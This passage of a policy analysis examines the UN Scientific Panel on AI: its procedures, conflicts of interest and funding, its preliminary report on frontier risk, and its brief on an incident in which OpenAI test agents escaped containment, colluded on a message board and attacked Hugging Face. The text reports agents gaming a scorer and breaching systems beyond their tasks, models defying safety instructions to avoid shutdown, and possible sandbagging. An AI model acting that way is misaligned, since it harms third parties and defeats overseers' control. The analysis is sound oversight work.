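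Resolution 79/325 requires members to take part in "drafting and reviewing", but it does not specify how they should draft, who should review the text or what happens when they disagree. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke writes that governments settled for a vague text because they could not agree on detailed principles. Oweke negotiated for the Group of 77 and China before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

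On the day the General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members, Britain's representative urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. In June, Britain asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology and how members and non-members had shared the drafting. In the automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the Co-Chairs describe their methods at some length but don't say whether the Panel will publish them.

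The members had divided themselves into seven working groups:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and farming
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Each member ranked the working groups and chose where to contribute. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule but had no extra say over its content. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and the whole Panel met weekly. At a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, members created an editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text.

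In Madrid they also discussed what to do if one person's strong objection to a conclusion might hold up the whole report. They decided that each member would read the finished text and approve or reject it. A member who rejected it could have the disagreement stated at the end of the report, but could not stop the others from publishing. Bengio said nobody had used this option.

This is a sensible way to deal with a lone objector, but it tells readers little about how much members disagreed. Someone can oppose a sentence, lose the argument and still approve the report as a whole. Ressa told the Assembly that dissent "stays visible". That may be true for the members, but the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes only a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues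 (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that this plays down disagreements that the members should show. They want competing views set side by side, with a stated level of confidence in each.

Their complaint matters a great deal for frontier risk because researchers differ widely about loss of control. A minister would want to know whether 38 of the Panel's 40 members accepted a warning or only 22 did.

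The Panel's account of its process mentions no outside review before publication either. The members describe the report as a basis for wider consultation, and Bengio told the Assembly that they might set up a way to consult experts and others beyond the Panel. They had only four months, so they could hardly have done much more. But outside review is especially important for a report on biological or cyber risk when the Panel has so few specialists in either field.

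The Panel has not published its procedures in the form that Britain asked for. Its report describes its process only briefly, mentioning more than 60 virtual meetings. When the report came out on 1 July, the Panel's UN website had no page for rules of procedure or declarations of interest, and the Panel appears to have published neither since. This is odd, because the members evidently have working rules and could publish them with almost no effort. Britain has already published principles and procedures for the *International AI Safety Report*, which shares a chair with the Panel.

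### The climate and biodiversity panels

Governments have far more say in the two older bodies the Panel most resembles, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES. The table is based on Oweke's comparison.

| | IPCC | IPBES | AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Governments, with experts | Governments, with experts | The members |
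| Who reviews drafts | Governments and experts | Governments and experts | The members |
| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | Governments | The members |
| Who makes the rules of procedure | A plenary of all member states | A plenary of all member states | The members |
| Length of a cycle | Six to seven years | Three years | One year |

Oweke thinks that any such body has to balance responsiveness to governments with scientific independence. Governments will ignore its findings if they feel it doesn't listen to them, but the findings won't be credible if governments have interfered with them. He isn't neutral, since the bloc he represented wanted governments to have a larger role, but he takes both risks seriously.

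The Panel's freedom has let it work quickly. Its members first met on 3 March and published on 1 July, 120 days later. On the IPCC's timetable, an assessment begun at the time of the Bletchley summit would be finished in 2029 or 2030, when the models it set out to assess would be obsolete.

The Panel's gain in candour is harder to judge. Its report warns of possible catastrophe, which the governments in New Delhi did not do. But the scientists still had to negotiate with one another, even without governments present. Ressa explained that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and she called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Oweke also points out that the older panels' long cycles leave time for extensive review, so the Panel is faster partly because it checks less.

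A government that has approved an IPCC summary cannot easily claim later that it never accepted the science. No government has accepted any part of the AI Panel's report, although this lack of commitment has not yet had consequences. Some governments also wanted a different kind of report. At the June briefing, the Group of 77 and China asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and Bengio explained that the Panel does not make any. India asked for equal attention to AI's benefits, and Russia wanted the members to concentrate on development and inequality. These requests indicate what the governments might complain about later, but they were not a rejection of the findings, which the governments had not yet seen.

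Governments have approved the IPCC's summaries for decades without doing most of what the science implies, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. The Panel's design looks right for assessing evidence on frontier risk, because an answer that came six years late would be useless. But if states tried to agree on thresholds based on that evidence, a reluctant government could reopen the debate over the science.

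### Disputes over independence

Every candidate for the Panel had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. As UN "experts on mission", they have promised not to take instructions from any government or other outside source. Ressa listed further safeguards in June, including confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can see the Panel's documents or attend its meetings.

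The resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. It also does not specify who should examine them or when a member must stay out of a discussion. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations from individual members and compared this with practice elsewhere. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The AI Panel is therefore not unusual in keeping the forms private, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone reviews them, which is a bigger weakness. The European Commission publishes declarations of interest for its own AI scientific panel, to which Bengio also belongs.

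Oweke doubts that the Panel can stay independent of the industry when four members work mainly for big American technology firms, some of which face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. The European Union raised a similar concern in June, asking how the Panel manages conflicts of interest in practice and how it keeps members' employers out of its deliberations.

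The four members from companies are too few to control the Panel. They come from four different companies, make up a tenth of the Panel and have no veto. Removing them would also deprive the Panel of expertise, since Nickel is one of the three members who clearly work on frontier safety, and company researchers know things about advanced models that outsiders do not. A published rule on when members must withdraw would deal with most of the conflicts of interest. For example, a researcher at Meta can help write about cyberattacks in general, but should probably withdraw when the Panel discusses a failure at Meta.

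Tucker and colleagues also worry that the report gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more prominence than the everyday harms of existing systems. They observe that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. They don't question anyone's integrity, but they argue that readers cannot tell whether the members ranked the subjects by importance or wrote about what they knew. Few members specialise in frontier risk, so their numbers cannot explain the emphasis, though a Co-Chair's influence might. Publishing how the Panel chooses its subjects would help to settle the matter and make its warnings harder to dismiss.

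Ukraine supported creating the Panel but abstained on the appointments because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said this person had close links with Russian institutions, including "managing a leading State-owned bank", and saw a possible conflict of interest. The representative evidently meant Neznamov, the only Russian on the list. According to his official biography, he is Managing Director of Human-Centric AI at Sberbank, a narrower role than running the bank, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

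Links to governments are common on the Panel, though. Yutaka Matsuo of Japan chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under the Cabinet Office, and Lu works for an Australian government agency. If ties to a state disqualified people, Guterres would have lost several more members, probably including some whom governments listen to. The promise to refuse instructions is a reasonable answer to open pressure, but it is less effective when a member already knows what an employer would like without being told.

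Some of the pressure could come from inside the UN. Oweke describes agencies that compete for shrinking donations, fight over mandates, lobby governments and interpret the rules to suit themselves. He writes that this is why governments wanted the UN to give the Panel administrative help but no advice on substance. They also did not want ODET to run the secretariat, and preferred to draw on a working group of all the UN bodies that deal with AI.

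ODET still coordinates the secretariat, with ODET's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, in charge. The office supplied nine of the 21 secretariat staff named in the report. Nine others were rapporteurs from five UN bodies, including ITU, UNESCO and the human rights office. The remaining three came from the United Nations University, a UN research institution, and helped draft and edit the text. The Panel arranged for them to answer to its members on content and to the university only on administration.

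That arrangement partly answers Britain's question about who wrote what. The UN says it neither directs the Panel's science nor approves its findings. Tucker and colleagues still want a clear separation between the Panel and ODET, which has policy aims of its own. There is no evidence that ODET has changed any finding. But it helped screen the candidates, runs the secretariat and raises the money, which is a lot of influence for an office that states had wanted to keep at a distance from the Panel.

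### Staff and money

The Assembly gave neither the Panel nor the Dialogue a budget. It asked the Secretary-General to support both "within existing resources", which in UN usage means without new money. In practice, UN bodies lend staff who already have other work. According to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, ITU, UNESCO, ODET and the Secretary-General's executive office form the Dialogue's joint secretariat, so the same few offices serve both bodies.

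Donations have to cover much of the rest. The resolution encourages states, companies, financial institutions and foundations to contribute to either body, including by funding travel to meetings for people from developing countries. The Panel's report lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology industry. Spain also hosted the Madrid meeting. Bengio called the meeting vital and asked governments to pay for more like it.

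The UN has published no sums for these donations. The report does not separate money from help in kind or mention any conditions. The resolution calls for contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names barely meets that requirement. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooling the contributions so that nobody can match a government's money to a particular piece of work.

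A shortage of money may threaten the Panel's work on frontier risk more than any donor's influence. Its members are unpaid and have other jobs, and in the months before the report most attended two or three Panel meetings a week. They had three people to help with drafting, and they have no technical staff to examine a dangerous new model. The resolution would allow an AI company to pay for such staff, as long as the UN made the contribution public.

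## The Panel's first report and how it treats frontier risk

The United Nations published the Panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva. It has 58 pages, of which 39 are text and the rest mostly references and lists of names. After an executive summary, the Panel explains why AI differs from earlier technologies and sets out general findings. It then covers seven domains, one for each of its working groups, and ends with the gaps in the evidence and its own plans.

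The members spent less than half of their four months writing the report. At the launch, Ressa told reporters that they had written it together "in about a month and a half" and that its figures ran through May, according to an automatic UN transcript. Bengio had told the General Assembly in June that a first report on this schedule could not be exhaustive, according to UN Transcripts.

### Evidence and confidence

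The Panel's reference list has 386 entries, including a few duplicates. It includes articles from *Science* and *Nature*, preprints, UN statistics, newspaper stories and AI companies' accounts of their own models. The Panel doesn't explain what it would accept as evidence, or how it weighed a company's technical report against an independent trial.

Some of the references on frontier risk are also old. The Panel cites a 2024 survey for the claim that models lie and cheat to avoid being shut down. It cites a 2015 paper, written well before today's chatbots existed, for the claim that reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped. Both claims are probably right, but a sceptical official who looked up the references could easily object that they are out of date.

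The Panel mostly signals uncertainty with words like "may" and "could", and doesn't grade its confidence in individual findings. It handles disagreement much better in economics than in frontier risk. On growth, it presents both a forecast that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years and a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. On jobs, it compares American data, in which the relative employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell by about 15%, with Danish data that show almost no effect. Readers can see how far apart the experts are and get some idea of why.

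The report has no such comparison for loss of control. Bengio gave part of one at the launch. He said that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, though he saw no evidence for it, while others expect the present trend to continue. He added that some people at AI companies think AI could be designing its own successors within 18 months to two years, and called himself agnostic. Including a paragraph like that in the report would have been more informative for governments than another statement that something "may" happen.

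### Findings on frontier risk

The Panel reports that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. This is the report's best-known figure, and it comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs for it, then looks at how long a task an AI agent (a system that plans and acts towards a goal by itself) can complete. A chart in the report shows a doubling time of 6.6 months at first and 4.6 months since October 2024, so the range seems to reflect acceleration more than doubt about the measurement. Tasks become about three times as long each year if their length doubles every seven months, and eight times as long if it doubles every four.

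The measure covers software work only, and an agent that can program for a whole day can't necessarily run a laboratory. Some press coverage left out this limit. According to the subtitle of The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story, "AI task complexity" is doubling every four to seven months, which is a much broader claim.

The Panel's evidence is most detailed on cyberattacks. Its longest case study covers the testing of Anthropic's Mythos and similar models in the spring of 2026. Within a few weeks, the models found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and allowed a remote attacker to crash a machine with two malformed data packets. Another was in video software, in code that automated tools had run five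 million times without detecting the flaw. On CyberGym, a test in which an agent must reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The Panel calls this a surge of 1,000%, although its figures work out to an increase of at least 1,300%. Much of the case study relies on Anthropic's description of its own product. The Firefox numbers are a useful partial check on that description, because Mozilla's engineers had to fix the bugs. The Panel notes that attackers and defenders can use the same ability, and that developers have limited who can use these models for that reason.

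The Panel offers far less on biological weapons. It writes that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. It gives no numbers and describes no experiments. Under its reading of the military exclusion in resolution 79/325, the Panel considers misuse by people outside governments but leaves out chemical and biological risks "to the extent that they concern military domain".

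The Panel defines deception as AI systematically misleading people or other AI agents about its knowledge, plans or capabilities. It reports that researchers increasingly observe this in practice, and that models in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. But it doesn't name the models, describe the set-up or say how often this happened. It also reports that some models can recognise when they are being tested. Such a model might deliberately do badly on tests for dangerous abilities, so a low score would be weak evidence that it lacks them.

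According to the Panel, loss of control becomes more likely for two reasons. First, companies are giving agents more freedom to act, while current oversight can't reliably detect a model that hides its aims. Second, AI is speeding up AI research. Agents beat human researchers on research engineering tasks of up to two hours, though they succeed less often on eight-hour tasks, and developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to accelerate progress until people can no longer keep up with the systems they are meant to control. The Panel doesn't estimate how likely this is or when it might happen.

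The Panel describes current safeguards more bluntly. It reports that companies set their own risk thresholds, which no outsider verifies, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse of a model once they have released its weights. Even for closed models, the Panel rates the developer's ability to prevent misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient".

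This gives states a usable diagnosis for three of the five coordination tasks: thresholds, tests and incident sharing. On incidents, the Panel mentions two independent databases and the European Union's coming duty to report serious incidents. It doesn't propose a remedy. When Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked at the launch why the Panel hadn't recommended an international body to examine models before release, Bengio answered that recommendations were not its role. The Panel applies this rule a little unevenly. Its governance chapter calls a "United Nations-based platform" a promising option for regular talks between frontier developers, governments and scientists, which comes close to recommending a role for the UN.

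### The evidence dilemma

The Panel's central idea is that policymakers need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but the evidence may arrive too late to act on. Bengio said at the launch that studies of AI's effect on jobs take a year or two. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, then by the time a two-year study of software agents came out, the agents on sale could complete tasks 11 to 64 times as long as the agents in the study could.

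The Panel borrowed the idea from the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The Safety Report warns that waiting may leave society exposed, but that acting too early may entrench measures that don't work. The UN Panel mentions the lack of "scientific grounding" for early decisions but puts more emphasis on the danger of delay. Ressa was more even-handed at the launch, saying that policy fails both when governments wait for evidence and when they act without it.

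The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Its answers include tests that resemble real work and change as models improve, methods for looking inside a model, and monitoring after release. These would produce evidence sooner, but governments would still have to judge how much evidence is enough.

States could avoid part of the problem by deciding in advance what they will do if a test gives a certain result. The Seoul ministers tried to do this with their plan for thresholds. The Safety Report covers such "if-then" commitments, and India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, highlights them in his foreword. The Panel could have explained how these commitments work without telling anyone to adopt them. Instead, it discusses risk thresholds only as limits that companies set for themselves.

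### How much of the report concerns frontier risk

The seven domain chapters contain 71 bulleted findings, which the Panel calls key points. The table gives two counts of the key points that concern frontier risk. The narrow count includes a key point if its main subject is cyberattacks on important systems, biological or chemical weapons, loss of control, or ways of keeping advanced systems under control. The wide count adds key points about testing or overseeing advanced AI in general.

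| Domain | Key points | Frontier risk, narrow count | Frontier risk, wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Economy | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Security, systems and environment | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Human rights, information and democracy | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Management, governance and reliability | 12 | 1 | 6 |
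| Total | 71 | 4 | 11 |

Frontier risk accounts for under 6% of the key points on the narrow count and about 15% on the wide count. Persuasion, disinformation and synthetic media get nine key points, the economy eight, and languages and cultural inclusion five. The main chapter on frontier risk also covers the environment, and it has the fewest key points of the seven chapters.

Counting by page gives a similar result. On four of the 39 pages of text, more than half of the words concern frontier risk in the narrow sense. Two of those pages cover agents and two cover cyberattacks. Counting frontier risk in the wide sense adds one page, on the difficulty of testing AI.

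The Panel lists seven gaps in the evidence, and only the one on biological and chemical misuse concerns frontier risk. Loss of control isn't on the list, despite the disagreement about it. None of the thematic briefs the Panel said it planned is about frontier risk either. They cover the environment, child safety and governance instruments, possibly followed by briefs on space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets.

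Frontier risk takes up a small part of the report but a much larger part of its publicity. One of the twelve paragraphs in the executive summary deals with it, and Reuters took its headline from that paragraph's phrase "catastrophic outcomes". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page, *Preliminary Report*, gives as its central warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* opens instead with the unequal distribution of AI's benefits.

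Tucker and colleagues' complaint about the prominence of catastrophic risk is fair as a description of the report's presentation, but the contents lean heavily the other way. The worse effect of dilution is that it makes the report less precise. Governments learn from it that biological misuse is a worry, but almost nothing to help them decide what to do about it.

### Comparison with the International AI Safety Report

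The 2026 edition of the Safety Report came out in February, shortly before the Delhi summit. It narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN Panel, and no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or the environment.

| | UN preliminary report | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI |
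| Authors | 40 Panel members | Over 30 writers, among more than 100 contributing experts |
| Role of governments | None in the text | Nominees comment on drafts; the writers decide |
| Outside review | None described | Specialists, companies and civil society groups |
| Length before the references | 46 pages | 156 pages |
| Space for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control | About 4 pages | 22 pages, in three dedicated sections |

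Governments are more involved in the Safety Report than in the UN Panel's report. The Safety Report's advisory panel has nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The published list includes China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, but not the United States. The nominees give technical feedback but can't veto anything. Britain's AI Security Institute supplies most of the secretariat, so the Safety Report depends more on a single government than the UN Panel does.

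The two reports also share contributors. Besides Bengio, these include the Panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who are senior advisers to the Safety Report. Agreement between the reports is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they had no contributors in common.

The Panel's report and the Safety Report agree on most things. Both found that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to manage its risks, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In an interview about the Safety Report, Yoshua Bengio told *Transformer* that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

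The Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, is more specific than the UN report. It says that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It also says that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The UN Panel left out the safeguards finding, which is probably the most useful single fact about biological risk for a government. The Safety Report also has a 50-page chapter on managing risks, a subject the UN report covers only in scattered paragraphs.

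The Safety Report was more reassuring about the present risk of loss of control. It found that agents could not yet act alone for long enough to make such scenarios real, according to a press summary that the forum user Paragone reposted. The Panel's report omits this qualification, which would have helped readers separate the current danger from the future one.

The UN report adds to the Safety Report. Its case study on Mythos covers events after February and shows how quickly a yearly report on cyber risk goes out of date. The Panel also pays more attention to how safeguards work outside rich countries. It reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local conditions, such as mobile-money scams in East Africa. The language gap matters for frontier risk everywhere because attackers can choose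 which language they use.

### Salvaggio's criticism and the next report

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that the Panel's definition of AI hides the people who build it. Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, compares it with earlier definitions. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined AI as a system that works towards "human-defined objectives". It dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also omits the phrase, but describes AI as "designed" to operate with some autonomy. The Panel defines AI as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither designers nor objectives.

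Salvaggio calls this "the system from nowhere". He fears that governments without their own researchers will adopt the definition and overlook the companies' choices. He also thinks that Bengio's warnings about existential risk help the industry by advertising how powerful its products are.

He quotes the definition accurately, and other passages support him. The Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a tendency to flatter users, which leaves out the companies that trained and released them. In a case study, it describes a chatbot's exchanges with a 14-year-old boy who then killed himself, but never names the company that ran the chatbot.

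The Panel does hold companies responsible, though usually as a group and seldom by name. Salvaggio therefore goes too far when he writes that the people responsible for the harms Ressa has documented are "effectively absent from the report". The Panel calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable" and traces it to choices in development and deployment. It also writes that private firms make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. Salvaggio himself praises a sentence about design decisions as a better starting point.

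His objection is weaker for loss of control, where the concern is that a system will do something its developers did not intend and cannot prevent. Explaining that risk requires describing what the system does, though a company can still be responsible for having trained and released it. The advertising argument is also doubtful, since a company gains little when the Panel tells every government that nobody checks the company's safety thresholds.

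Neither the Panel nor its Co-Chairs appear to have replied to Salvaggio. At the launch, two weeks before Salvaggio's article, Bengio said that AI is "not some God-given thing" and that people develop it under rules and incentives they can change. Salvaggio would probably accept this, and one more sentence could add it to the definition.

Salvaggio wants the next edition to name the developers, data annotators, moderators and decision-makers behind AI. The Panel plans to publish its next annual report in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Its press release calls this its first comprehensive report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), and it had not been published by early December 2026. The Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced its first thematic brief, issued on 21 September. The brief's subject was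 not on the Panel's July list of plans.

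## The Panel's brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

On 8 July 2026, a week after the Panel published its preliminary report, AI agents that OpenAI was testing set up an unauthorised message board. Three days later, hundreds of them attacked another company. The Panel's next annual report was not due until May 2027, so it needed a thematic brief to inform governments sooner. The United Nations had promised in July that the Panel would write such briefs as AI evolved, and the first came out on 21 September 2026.

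### What the agents did

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable internal research model, could exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it had isolated the test environment from the internet and disabled certain safeguards to see the models' full abilities.

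The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. METR thinks they joined mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

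Agents also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs.

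### From the incident to loss of control

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, treats these events as a warning about one possible route to loss of control. It defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably steer an autonomous system, limit what it does or shut it down. The word "reliably" matters because humans did not lose control permanently in this case. The attack ended and OpenAI deactivated the research model, but for several days hundreds of agents did things that nobody at OpenAI had asked for, and nobody stopped them.

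Bengio says in the Panel's press release that researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to loss of control:

- a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what people intended
- the capability to pursue that goal
- an environment that allows it

He says that all three came together in the summer of 2026, "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents' goal was to get a passing score by almost any means. They were capable enough to break into a company's systems and to organise themselves in their hundreds. The test environment had gaps that let them communicate and reach the internet.

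The Panel's immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not improving as fast as capabilities. It is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It attributes this partly to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the task properly, and to reward tampering, in which it interferes with the scoring. If the Panel is right, better isolation would help only for a while, because a more capable agent might understand the safeguards and plan around them.

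The Panel concludes that stopping this incident does not show that humans will keep control of more capable agents. This inference is sound but limited, because it doesn't show that humans will lose control either. The Panel accepts this and gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. It acknowledges that some experts find human extinction plausible while others consider it highly unlikely. It should have described this disagreement in the preliminary report.

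Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject most of this reasoning. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. In their account, the company gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They ask why the Panel chose this case, and why it treated a familiar failure of security and oversight as a new problem specific to agents. They also object to reading the agents' written reasoning as if a human-like mind had produced it. The Panel writes, for instance, that some agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of the group.

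The late-May warnings support their view of OpenAI's conduct. So does a section heading in OpenAI's report, where the company says that guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The company therefore believed it had a suitable safeguard and had not applied it to the tests. But METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Whether or not an agent's log entry reflects real understanding, the agent wrote it and then took part. Anyone who relies on instructions to restrain agents needs to know this, and an account confined to OpenAI's negligence would omit it.

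The Panel notes that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". This partly answers Salvaggio's complaint that the preliminary report hid the people who build AI. Tucker and colleagues think the Panel then forgets this, and the phrase about willing agents suggests they have a point.

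### Options borrowed from other industries

The Panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do, so it presents practices from other high-risk industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicine and cybersecurity, as options rather than recommendations. These practices include incident reporting, scrutiny by independent experts, and layered safeguards (defence in depth), so that one failure does not lead to disaster. The Panel warns that they may not be enough for agents that are more autonomous and harder to monitor.

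It also discusses civil liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes, and how insurers could reward safer conduct. It notes that courts would struggle to establish what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses might be too large for one firm to cover. Tucker and colleagues think the Panel gives liability too little weight, because corporate misconduct is reason enough to act without first settling the argument about extinction. Liability would give Hugging Face a good basis for a claim. It would be less useful to a government in another country that wanted to know whether its hospitals were exposed to the same kind of attack, because courts award damages after the harm and deal with one case at a time.

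The Panel's most ambitious suggestion is that AI safety may now be a question of "collective security" and no longer one for companies alone. At the UN, collective security means that states treat a threat to one as a concern for all. The Panel reasons that a local failure could spread across companies and borders, and that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. This is the best argument for incident sharing that either UN body has produced, although it is a finding rather than an instruction.

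The choice of comparisons still influences the reader. Governments regulate aviation and nuclear power strictly, and an official who reads about them in a paper on AI agents will probably conclude that AI agents need strict regulation too. The press release is less restrained than the brief's method would suggest. In it, Panel member Qinghua Lu says that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", which is effectively advice, though it doesn't favour any particular law.

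### Ten weeks and second-hand evidence

The Panel published its brief 72 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. It spent most of that time waiting for evidence. The incident was public by 21 July, but three days later OpenAI was still promising a technical report without giving a date, and executives at other AI companies were demanding details, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and METR both published on 26 August. The Panel's brief followed 26 days later, which is quick given that its 40 members are unpaid and have other jobs.

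The wait also improved the brief. If the Panel had published in July, it would probably have given governments the wrong explanation of the incident. The Decoder summarised OpenAI's first account as saying that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded a month later that this was not their main motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the incident mainly as a security issue and later came to understand that misaligned strategies had driven it.

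The Panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research. It mentions no interviews with OpenAI's staff and no logs that it obtained itself, and resolution 79/325 gives it no power to demand either. METR's investigators had much better access. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

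The independent investigation was still limited to seven questions that OpenAI and METR had agreed on in advance. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. The Panel's more serious lesson is about training, so it depends on OpenAI's account and other research rather than on that investigation. Outsiders also cannot easily rerun the tests, because OpenAI has restricted access to the research model and METR could not query it.

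OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them. It also admits that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting decisions. METR is unusually open about all this, and its evidence is still far better than a press statement. But the Panel could not correct these weaknesses, because it could not go to the company and look for itself.

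The brief is an "advance unedited version", which in UN usage means that the organisation's editors have not finished with it. The label does not indicate how carefully anyone checked the science. The Panel promises to post updated versions and keep a list of the earlier ones, which is sensible for a subject that changes this quickly. No government softened the brief, but the press release does not mention any outside review or how many of the 40 members approved the text. Readers therefore can't tell whether a specialist outside the Panel looked for mistakes in it.

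### What sharing incidents would require

A brief that arrives after ten weeks can help governments make policy but is too late to help stop an attack. States that wanted to share incident reports would first need a common definition of an incident. Some public records already exist. By 21 July, the OECD's incident monitor had an entry on the breach, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), which classed the breach as an incident because the malfunction had led directly to a cyberattack. But the entry is an AI-generated summary, and the OECD warns that it does not represent its official views. It is useful for counting incidents but cannot replace a confidential report from the company involved.

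Companies would also need a duty to report, because under voluntary disclosure they choose what to reveal and when. In a separate case, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody (2026) writes that the company seems to have known about this for many months before it became public.

The reporting duty would have to cover unreleased models. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of some serious incidents, but Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that the July attack probably falls outside those rules because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. That would be a serious gap, since a company's most capable models are often unreleased.

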